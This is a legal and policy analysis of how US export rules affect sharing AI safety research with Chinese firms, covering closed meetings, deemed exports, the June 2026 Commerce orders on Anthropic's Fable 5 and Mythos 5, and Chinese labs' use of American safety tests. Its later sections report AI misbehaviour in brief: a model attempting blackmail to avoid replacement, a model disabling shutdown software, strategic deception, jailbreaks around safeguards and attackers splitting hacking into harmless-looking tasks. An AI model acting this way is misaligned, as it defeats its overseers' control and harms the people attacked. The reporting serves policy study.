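Training courses can qualify too. In question C(6), a company taught proprietary courses on machine tools. BIS said the company couldn't use the exclusion for university teaching, but that its classes might count as open seminars if the fee reflected the cost of running them rather than the cost of producing the information. An American evaluation company could therefore teach its test methods to a class that includes Huawei engineers, provided that anyone interested could enrol at a reasonable price and repeat what they learned. Few companies would want to teach their best methods this way, since their competitors could also enrol.

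### Four kinds of meeting

The table applies the old answers and the rule's current wording to four common formats. The entries on selective and unattributed meetings are interpretations, because neither the rule nor the old answers fully cover them.

| Meeting | Under the old answers | Under the present wording | What remains unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public conference | Open | Open | Private conversations between sessions |
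| Invitation-only workshop that posts its talks | Open if qualified people could apply and take notes | Probably the same; the posted talks are published in any case | The discussion, and anything left out of the posted talks |
| Meeting where people may use what they hear but not name the speaker | Depends on who could apply | Probably not open if outsiders can't apply | Anything new that people say |
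| Confidential session between two companies | Not open | Not open | Anything new that people say |

Suppose an invitation-only workshop meets on Monday and posts its slides on Friday. If outsiders couldn't apply to attend, the slides are still unpublished on Monday, even though everyone expects them to appear. The clause on submissions doesn't solve this, because it covers material that authors send to the organisers of open gatherings. A speaker can avoid the problem by posting her slides before the workshop.

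The third format usually follows the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who said it. This shouldn't by itself prevent a talk from counting as published, because an engineer can still teach the method to her whole company if she leaves out the speaker's name. Such meetings usually fail the test because only invited people can attend. If any qualified researcher could apply to attend, the organisers would have a good argument that the meeting was open.

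### What people can say in a closed meeting

Holding a meeting that fails this test is legal. The test determines only whether sharing information there counts as publishing it. The EAR still lets an American in a closed room explain a published paper or argue about how governments should license AI models.

Whether a researcher needs a licence to reveal unpublished technology to foreign participants depends, as usual, on the item, the recipient and the use. Suppose 20 researchers meet privately in Singapore, and an American wants to describe her company's unpublished method for detecting when a model has identified an input as a test. The method is EAR99. If the Chinese participants work for Moonshot and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, she ordinarily needs no licence. If an engineer from Zhipu is also there, she needs a licence to give the same talk, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. She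 could leave the method out or, more awkwardly, ask the engineer to miss that session.

Meeting in Singapore doesn't change this. Under question B(4), a conference's location didn't affect whether it was open, and American technology remains subject to the EAR abroad.

The speaker therefore needs to know who is coming. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) advises organisers to consider keeping attendance confidential, because this makes it easier for some people to attend and speak freely. Organisers can keep names from the press and still give speakers a list of participants and their employers.

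Guest and colleagues also suggest guidelines against sharing technical specifics, and a focus on conceptual questions. They worry that participants could spread insights about building more powerful systems. Companies might then refuse to send their staff, and more developers would gain know-how that they could use recklessly. Following these guidelines would also reduce the legal risk, since participants would reveal less unpublished technology. But it would remove some of the most useful material. For example, an engineer might hear that a test is "sensitive to settings" but not which settings matter.

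### What is known about the US-Chinese meetings

Several groups hold "Track II" dialogues, in which US and Chinese experts meet without representing their governments. The groups' legal approach to the export rules doesn't appear to be public, but some of the dialogues' formats and results are.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior scientists. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Each produced a public statement. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, shows that Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University signed the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto signed the Beijing and Venice ones.

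These statements are mostly about policy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting, calls for emergency preparedness, independent audits and research into how to verify safety claims. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes one proposal, which would require developers to show their own governments that their systems won't cross agreed red lines. A Chinese company can learn from this what the scientists want governments to require, but not how to build a test that would meet the requirement. The statements are also poor evidence of what the scientists told each other privately.

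Less is known about talks held in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which relays a January 2024 Financial Times report, says that scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met representatives of Tsinghua and other Chinese state institutions. The organisers had briefed the White House, as well as British and Chinese officials. Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* says that the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened the talks and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part.

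The talks were therefore not the meeting between American AI companies and their main Chinese competitors that some headlines suggested. Participants told the Financial Times that they discussed the technology's risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. Firstpost, another outlet that relayed the report, mentions misinformation and threats to social cohesion. No joint statement from the talks appears to be public. These accounts all rely on the same newspaper report, so they can't confirm each other, and they don't show whether anyone shared an unpublished method.

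The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American participant in the dialogue, says that it lets experts explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability". He also says that officials have too little time to study every issue in depth themselves. These are reasons to meet privately even if nobody brings secret technology.

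Private meetings can still get close to sensitive subjects. An unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop (2024) that acceptable error rates came up in another Track II dialogue, where a Chinese official suggested, perhaps as a joke, that 75 percent safety would be enough. An American who responded by explaining how to measure and reduce a weapon's error rate would have to consider the State Department's rules on military know-how as well as the EAR.

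The governments held their own, separate talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists officials from the White House, State Department and Commerce Department on the American side, and calls the discussion "candid and constructive". The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. Ryan Hass, Edelman's colleague at Brookings, calls them "shambolic" and blames poor preparation, saying the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda.

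### Describing a system in general terms

The EAR exclude "non-proprietary system descriptions", even if they haven't been published. This is relevant to private meetings, where people often want to explain roughly how their safeguards work.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the exclusion in 2016. Its draft had referred to "general" system descriptions, but BIS dropped that word as ambiguous. Five commenters objected to "non-proprietary", arguing that some proprietary descriptions should also be free of control. BIS kept the word, explaining that whether the holder "would readily share" a technology with competitors is a fairly reliable sign of whether the EAR cover it.

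Suppose an American company uses one program to screen users' questions, another to check the model's answers, and a human team to review the worst cases. If the company would be willing to show this arrangement to a rival, its engineer can probably describe it to Zhipu. She can't rely on the exclusion if she explains how the company trained the screening program to catch more attacks at lower cost, because a rival would want that information and the company would want to keep it secret.

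Some companies share safety information with competitors under a confidentiality agreement. This is weak evidence that they would "readily" share it, since they insisted on secrecy. The exclusion's boundary is also vague. BIS did not define "system" when it adopted the rule, and it rejected a separate exclusion for information about an item's basic function or purpose, partly because the phrase was too vague. An engineer who wants to share more than the kind of diagram companies show customers should look for another basis for doing so.

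### Answering emails and fixing code

Suppose an American researcher has published a paper on testing models for deception, and a Zhipu engineer emails about it. The researcher can restate the paper in simpler words, translate a paragraph or send the engineer a public textbook chapter, because all of this repeats published information.

Then he asks why the test gives odd results on his model. If she tells him about a setting her team discovered after finishing the paper, she is giving him something new. If she works at a university, the fundamental research exclusion may cover it. In the old question D(6), BIS relied on that exclusion to let an American correspond with an Iranian expert about research on a tightly controlled subject. If she works for a company that can keep the discovery secret, she needs a licence to tell Zhipu, unless the company first lets her post the explanation publicly.

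Encrypting the email doesn't remove the licence requirement. Under the 2016 rule, sending properly encrypted technology across a border isn't an export if no third party can read it and the sender doesn't mean to store it in China. But she would still need a licence to give the Zhipu engineer the decryption key.

**Repairing a private program.** The same engineer might send his company's private evaluation code to California and ask the American to find a bug. The EAR don't control imports, so she can receive it. Once the code is in the United States, it is subject to the EAR like any other unpublished software there. Read literally, the rules require her to get a licence to send it back to Zhipu, even if she hasn't changed it.

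Her explanation of the repair can be technology too. BIS says modifying an item's design creates a new item, and technology for the modified design counts as technology for developing or producing that new item. A phone call about how to redesign the scoring program could therefore need a licence even if she never returns the file. If the program is already in a public repository, she can post the repair there instead.

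None of this ordinarily needs a licence if the engineer's company is unlisted and the code and advice are EAR99.

### Consulting and working in China

In the old question F(1), an American professor asked whether he needed a licence to advise a company in a developing country that wanted to make very small electronic devices. BIS answered, "Quite possibly you do." It said applying "personal knowledge or technical experience" abroad was an export of that knowledge, and he would need a licence or a licence exception if any part of it dealt with technology that required a licence.

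In 2015, BIS considered adding this principle to its definition of a release. The draft covered Americans abroad who use their knowledge in a way that reveals technology or software to foreigners. BIS left the clause out of the final rule because the provisions on inspection and on oral or written exchanges already covered the same conduct. The principle therefore still applies, but only if a consultant reveals technology or software.

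Much of what a consultant offers is more than a test score but less than an unpublished method. She might tell a client which five of 50 published tests to run and which results to distrust. Her reasons may come from years of work that nobody has written up, so she can't assume her advice counts as published just because the tests are. With a listed client, she would be safer teaching from public material.

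The old answers also covered conversations with Chinese scientists. In D(3), an American at a university wanted to tell a visiting Chinese expert on ceramics and composite materials about unpublished results in those fields. BIS said this probably needed no licence, since unrestricted university research would count as fundamental. It also warned the American to assume that someone would later debrief the visitor about anything of potential military value, and offered to put him in touch with government scientists if he was worried. Under D(4), the American could have the same conversation in China.

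BIS was more cautious in D(5), where the American asked about working in the expert's laboratory in China. This is probably because a conversation can be limited to the results of one open project, while someone who works in a laboratory for six months draws on everything she knows.

An AI researcher on sabbatical would face the same difficulty. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has no known listing, she could ordinarily use her unpublished EAR99 know-how without a licence. At the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is listed, she could join a project whose results everyone intends to publish, but she would need a licence to teach her colleagues a private method from her last job. She should also check her laptop before she leaves, because the rule on encrypted files doesn't cover technology she means to store in China.

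### Support for weapons and military intelligence

The EAR's main restriction on services is in the eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to American companies, and to anyone in the United States.

These people need a licence to "support" work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere in the world. They also need one to support work on nuclear explosives or missiles in China, or to support Chinese military intelligence. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these activities. Unpaid advice may also count, because a service doesn't have to be paid.

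The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the limit on military intelligence in 2021, saying that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required the President to control Americans' activities in connection with foreign military intelligence services. BIS reviews licence applications for support to military intelligence with a presumption of denial. For the weapons categories, it will refuse a licence if the support would make a material contribution.

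Public information is not exempt from these limits. Section 744.6 exempts published information and fundamental research only from the separate restrictions on helping China make advanced chips. An American who knowingly trains a Chinese military intelligence unit to use an evaluation method published on arXiv may therefore need a licence for the training. The definition of support also includes sending an item that isn't subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, if the sender knows that military intelligence will use it. On a literal reading, this could apply to an American in Singapore who emails a public program to such a unit in China.

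Posting a paper publicly is different because the author isn't providing a service to a particular unit and ordinarily doesn't know who will use her work. BIS could point out that a paid researcher is performing "employment" and that almost any good paper "may assist" a foreign intelligence service. But reading the rule that way would make ordinary scientific publishing depend on government permission, and BIS would have great difficulty defending it in court.

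The limit on biological weapons matters most for safety testing. Suppose an unlisted Chinese developer hires an American biologist to test whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Even if Bloomfield and colleagues are right that the rule shouldn't cover such testing, she should avoid correcting the model's wrong answers in her report, because the corrections could help someone make the weapon. If she learns that a weapons programme will receive her results, she needs a licence to continue.

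US government employees are exempt from the restrictions on supporting military intelligence when they do so as part of their official duties in an authorised government programme. An academic in a Track II dialogue can't use that exemption just because officials know about the meeting.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending these limits to defined military end users, military production and intelligence end users. As of 13 August 2026, the proposal was not part of section 744.6. If the bureau adopts it, an American could need a licence to give even public AI safety training to a Chinese military unit that has nothing to do with intelligence.

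## Chinese nationals working inside US AI laboratories

If someone at an AI company in San Francisco explains an unpublished training method to a colleague who is a Chinese citizen, the EAR treat the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. This makes little practical difference to most AI safety work, because the company doesn't need a licence. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to share its two newest models even with its own foreign employees.

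### Which employees the rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the deemed-export rule to technology and source code, but not to object code. Letting a Chinese employee run a compiled program is therefore not a deemed export, but showing her its unpublished source code is. This exclusion is of limited help to safety teams because researchers usually share evaluation programs as source code. It also applies only inside the United States. If she downloads the compiled program while visiting Hangzhou, the company has exported software to China.

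Whether a Chinese employee counts as a foreign person depends on her immigration status, not her birthplace. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports Licensing Guidelines*, the licence requirements don't apply to releases to permanent residents (green card holders) or to "protected individuals" under immigration law, such as refugees and people with asylum. The bureau applies the rule to every other foreign national, including students, visiting scholars and diplomats. An employee whose green card application is pending remains a foreign person.

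The rule does not cover permanent residents and refugees because the EAR's definition of "foreign person" excludes them. A company therefore has no export-control reason to treat these employees differently from citizens. If it keeps them off a project anyway, it could break the hiring discrimination law from which the EAR takes the category of "protected individuals."

When an employee has held citizenship or permanent residence in more than one foreign country, the Bureau of Industry and Security generally goes by whichever the person obtained last.

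| Employee in the United States | Where the "export" goes |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | China |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada | Canada |
| Person born in China who later became a British citizen | United Kingdom |
| Canadian citizen who later became a permanent resident of China | China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | Nowhere, because the rule doesn't apply |
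| Chinese citizen with asylum in the United States | Nowhere, if she meets the conditions in immigration law |

The test is easy to apply but measures risk only roughly. A company may need a licence to show a controlled chip design to a Chinese graduate who has lived in California for ten years, but not to show it to someone who got a green card last week.

### What a Chinese employee can ordinarily see

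A company needs a licence for a deemed export only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives EAR99 technology as an example of something whose release can be a deemed export without requiring a licence. An American company can ordinarily give a Chinese employee its private test for deception, the source code and the notes on what went wrong, just as it could email them to an unlisted company in Hangzhou. Published papers are outside the EAR, and so are research results that the company has cleared for publication without restriction.

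Chinese citizenship alone doesn't put someone on the Entity List, so the list doesn't ordinarily affect Chinese nationals who work at US labs. Sharing is riskier with a visiting researcher who still works for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is on the list. BIS could treat unpublished code that he receives as going to the academy, particularly if he came to take such code back to it.

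Some unpublished safety work involves technology on the control list. A team designing a chip that can prove which training runs it performed may need the confidential design of an advanced AI chip. A team testing whether a model can break into computers may develop intrusion software, and the list covers some technology for developing such software, with exceptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A test of a model's biological knowledge may contain instructions for producing a controlled toxin. The company would have to check whether it needs a licence before showing any of this to a Chinese employee, but it can often keep her on the project by withholding only the controlled part.

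### Foreign experts and biological testing

Bloomfield and colleagues make the most detailed case that the deemed-export rule hinders safety testing. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, evaluators ask it to design pathogen sequences, write matching laboratory protocols and plan how to acquire what is needed. They also record how easily they got around its safeguards. Their prompts, the model's answers and the final report can contain controlled technology, such as proprietary information about producing Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain or ricin. A model trained only on public data can still combine facts in a new way, so a company can't assume the model's answers count as published.

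How much this hinders a test depends on the expert's nationality. Under the EAR, companies can share some of this biological technology without a licence if the recipient is from a country in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. China isn't a member, so a Chinese biologist is more likely to need a licence than a British one. BIS can issue a licence that covers repeated releases to named people for several years, so a company can more easily accept the wait for a permanent employee than for an outside expert it hires for one test.

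The State Department's rules are stricter, and they cover biological agents designed or modified for military use. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign colleague about weaponising anthrax could need the department's approval. The department's exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents.

They want both departments to confirm that genuine safety tests serve American interests, explain which licences apply, and answer applications by a guaranteed deadline. OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, so that companies wouldn't have to apply each time. It is unclear whether either department has formally replied.

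The article doesn't describe any test that a company delayed or dropped because of the rules. OpenAI's request is better evidence that the rules cause problems for companies, although OpenAI would also benefit from needing fewer licences. Bloomfield and colleagues also see a use for the controls. A developer may be responsible for a deemed export if its public model gives a foreign user controlled information about a pathogen, which is a good reason to test the model before releasing it.

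### Three letters in June 2026

That warning was about particular answers from a model. Six months later, the Commerce Department restricted access to two entire models.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had some safeguards removed and went to a smaller group.

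On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter requiring Anthropic to get an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model, including deemed exports. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account of it. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* adds that the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter changing it.

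Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered "any foreign national", including those on its own staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the order used the EAR's definition, which leaves out lawful permanent residents. A Chinese engineer with a green card could therefore keep using the models without a licence, but a British colleague on a work visa could not. Several news reports read the term too broadly, as covering all non-citizens.

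Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, but its older models stayed available.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, former White House AI czar David Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users a working cyber weapon. Sacks said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow trick that exposed minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. The letter gave no explanation that would settle this. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026).

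On 26 June, a second letter lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 only. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter's exemption for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The annex covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), but DW described a small group of cybersecurity firms. Semafor's account better matches Anthropic's announcement, which referred to organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

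On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the models, and work with the government on how to release current and future ones. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

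| Period | Anthropic's foreign staff using Mythos 5 | Anthropic's foreign staff using Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence needed | Licence needed |
| After 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

For four days, a Chinese employee on a work visa could use the version with fewer safeguards without a licence but needed one for the safer version.

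The licence requirement had already ended when the National Law Review wrote in July that Mythos was still limited to approved American institutions. The article may have accurately described whom Anthropic was serving. Anthropic had also restricted Mythos to selected customers before the order.

### Why lawyers called the order new

Commerce relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology, and on the military-intelligence provision in section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The second is an awkward basis for restricting nationals of allies such as Canada. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that BIS had regularly used is-informed letters to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Commerce's letter went much further by covering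 every foreign person in the world. Even the Biden administration's control on model weights had waived its new licence requirement for foreign employees of American companies.

Lawyers also doubted that using a model involves an export at all. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have wanted to control. The weights fit the rules most easily, because anyone who can copy them has the model itself. Particular answers might also qualify as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Ordinary use of the running model is the hardest to fit, but Commerce had to control it to cut off customers.

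Fable runs on Anthropic's computers, so a customer who types in a question receives an answer but never the model's weights or source code. The law firm Mayer Brown notes that BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of software as outside export controls, as long as the seller transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which it would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* similarly observes that the rules were written for separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas people can use a hosted model at any time.

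Commerce could reply that access to a model gradually gives the technology away, because a rival company can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this practice, called distillation.

The Harvard Law Review doubts that the risk of distillation makes a chatbot's answers a controlled release. BIS has said that potential access to technology isn't a release. It also leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that risk doesn't make object code a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat the answers as one.

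The Review also suggests, less persuasively, that Anthropic might have argued that Fable was outside the EAR as widely distributed software. But Fable's users could only send it questions. They couldn't get a copy or pass one on, so it is hard to see how Anthropic had published the model.

Four members of Congress, from both parties, also questioned the procedure. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for identifying emerging technology. Kessler told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that is-informed letters don't require one. His answer covers the EAR power but doesn't explain how Commerce could also use the Act's power over emerging technology without following the process the Act requires.

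### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes litigation software, sued the government in a Washington federal court on 23 June. It had employees in Canada and had built its product around Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from certain controls. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

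The government withdrew the order a week later. As of December 2026, no ruling or dismissal in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* appears to be public. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide, and Legion can answer that Commerce expressly reserved the right to reimpose the requirement. If the judge dismisses the case because the order was withdrawn, the legal status of access to a hosted model will remain as uncertain as it was in June.

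### Papers about a model under a letter

A letter under section 744.22(b) can cover only items subject to the EAR, so on 13 June a Chinese safety researcher at Anthropic could still read published papers about Fable and Mythos, discuss them with colleagues, and email the papers to Zhipu. Without a licence, she couldn't receive the models' weights or, on Commerce's reading, type a question into either model.

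It was less clear whether the letter covered her team's unpublished notes. The letter named the models, not everything written about them. A private record of how often Fable refused dangerous requests isn't the model. An internal file on how its safeguards work is closer to being part of it, and a cautious lawyer might have kept that file from foreign staff until BIS explained what the letter meant. BIS could also have named such files in the letter, even if they had been EAR99 and free to share that morning.

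Anthropic needed a licence to show Mythos to one Chinese employee, but it could arguably have published the weights to the whole world without one, because BIS doesn't treat making technology public as a controlled export. No responsible company would have tried this, and BIS would surely have fought it.

Other laboratories could receive similar letters. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the government's voluntary process for releasing new models. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which foreign employees can reach an advanced model indirectly, for example through a coding assistant that sends it requests. To keep its safety team working after such a letter, a laboratory would also need to know which team members are foreign persons and which of their tasks they could do with published material or an older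 model.

### Effects on safety researchers

For two weeks, the order legally barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using Mythos without a licence. The same restriction applied to Fable for 18 days. There appear to be no public figures on how many of these staff worked on safety or how many were Chinese, and no public account of a safety project that stopped.

The order could also restrict outside testing. Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total, alongside its own teams, trying to break Fable's safeguards. Under the order, a British tester would have needed a licence to check whether Anthropic had fixed the flaw that worried the US government.

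The clearest complaints came from people who use AI to protect software. HEAL Security reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Baran later counted more than 100 researchers who objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. That is good evidence that the ban disrupted cybersecurity, but these people mostly use models to find flaws in other programs, not to study whether the models themselves are safe.

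Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the order to persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to go home, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). No count of such departures appears to be public, and the government withdrew the order so quickly that it may have changed few people's plans.

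If Marcus is right, the order will have worked against its purpose. A researcher who moves back to Beijing takes years of unpublished know-how with her. She would still need a licence to teach an American company's private methods to a listed firm, but BIS would struggle to find out if she did it without one.

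## What safety material Chinese firms receive and use

Chinese engineers can lawfully read nearly everything American companies publish about AI safety and run the code those companies post. How much this helps depends largely on what the companies leave out.

### What American developers publish

Research papers usually explain a method well enough for a skilled team to rebuild it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, describes filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. The researchers listed permitted and forbidden subjects, had a model generate examples from the list, and trained the filters on those examples. In automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but they increased the computing needed to run the model by about 24 percent. Anthropic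 released neither the filters nor the training examples. A Chinese company can generate its own examples but has to work out which ones matter.

Safety frameworks are easier to copy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes the internal group that reviews the evidence before a launch. Another company could adopt the same thresholds and set up a similar group, but it couldn't learn from the framework how OpenAI's reviewers argued about a borderline model.

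System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, contain more results but often too little detail for others to repeat a test. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs. The card summarised the scenario but did not include all the prompts. A month later, Anthropic researchers posted the code for a related study of 16 models, including DeepSeek-R1. A Chinese developer can run that code on its own model and compare the results.

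*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, is the most useful record of which test datasets evaluators share and which they keep private. It lists the tests CAISI ran on the Chinese model and notes which are public. ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into an attack. CAISI's own collection of 285 hacking puzzles is also public, but CAISI keeps its malicious cyber requests, its sensitive biology questions and its test of whether outsiders can hijack an AI agent private.

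A Chinese company can use CAISI's public tests to measure how well its model attacks software, but it can't run the private tests that show whether the model refuses cyber requests. Publishing the private tests could spoil them. The company can still write similar questions itself, and the jailbreaks that CAISI combined with its cyber requests came from public sources.

Open safeguard models are the easiest safety material to use. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifies messages under a policy that the developer writes, so a Chinese company can apply its own rules without retraining the model. OpenAI released the weights but not the training data. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, recommends that the two countries cooperate on external tools such as content filters, because they can discuss these without revealing how their models are built.

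Incident reports are the hardest safety material to learn from. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic explained that the attackers had divided the operation into harmless-looking tasks, a useful warning to any developer. But it left out the attackers' prompts, the names of most victims and the technical traces that would help others recognise the same attack.

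### Evidence that Chinese companies use it

Moonshot used an American tool and an American technique to test its Kimi K2 model, according to its July 2025 technical report. The tool was Promptfoo, an open-source program from a California start-up that generates attacks and analyses the replies. One of the attacks was Crescendo, a method from Microsoft researchers that starts with innocent questions and gradually escalates. The report doesn't show that the results changed how Moonshot trained or released the model.

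DeepSeek also ran American safety tests. After peer reviewers asked for more information, it added a safety evaluation to its R1 paper, which it had first released in January 2025 and which Nature published that September. The evaluation included HarmBench, a set of harmful requests developed partly by the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, and a New York University test for social bias. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own and considerably better with a separate filter.

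In September 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, an open-weight substitute for American safeguard models. Its models classify messages as safe, unsafe or "controversial", and one version checks an answer while another model is still writing it. The team developed Qwen3Guard mostly independently, but used some American test sets to compare it with Meta's Llama Guard and other rivals.

Z.ai relied more on Chinese work. In 2025, it reported GLM-4.5's results on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test created by researchers at Tsinghua University. It was publishing less by June 2026, when it released GLM-5.2. CAISI found that Z.ai had reported no results of its own for safeguards, agent security or cyber abilities. The company may have run such tests privately.

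Shanghai AI Laboratory ran its own evaluation of 18 models for seven kinds of severe risk in July 2025, according to the Foreign Affairs essay. The laboratory found biological and chemical risks in most of the models and signs that several would deceive people strategically. The essay notes that these findings mirror those of American developers. This could mean that the laboratory learned from American research, or just that similar models have similar problems.

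It is equally hard to trace the origins of a test by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua. *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, an October 2026 Reuters story in The Straits Times, reports that Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests when it was warned of an imminent shutdown, and in 2 percent when it was also explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Palisade Research, a California non-profit, had published a very similar experiment in 2025. Fangcun may have adapted it, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove that.

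Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service and received no money or private access from the company. Its report is an unusual example of a Chinese group publicly assessing a Chinese model, and it shows that published methods can be useful in China even if the model's developer ignores them.

These examples are good evidence that Chinese companies run published tests, which take little work and produce results they can include in a technical report. There is much less evidence that they have adopted the more demanding practices in American safety frameworks. None of the four companies' reports describes delaying a launch because of a safety result. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an opinion post, claims that outside engagement with Chinese companies on safety frameworks has had some success, but gives no example. The post also calls it condescending to assume that Chinese companies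 can't develop safety measures themselves, and Qwen3Guard is evidence that they can.

### How well Chinese safeguards work

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, and NIST warned in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that their security weaknesses could endanger developers and consumers. The Foreign Affairs essay gives the evaluation's figures for the R1-0528 model, which accepted malicious instructions 12 times more often than leading American models. It also gave harmful answers to standard jailbreaks 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

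GLM-5.2's results in July 2026 were more mixed.

| What CAISI tested | How | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 requests with an openly harmful purpose, asked plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
| Building software attacks | 10 ExploitBench tasks, up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set, scored for compliance and detail but not accuracy | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |
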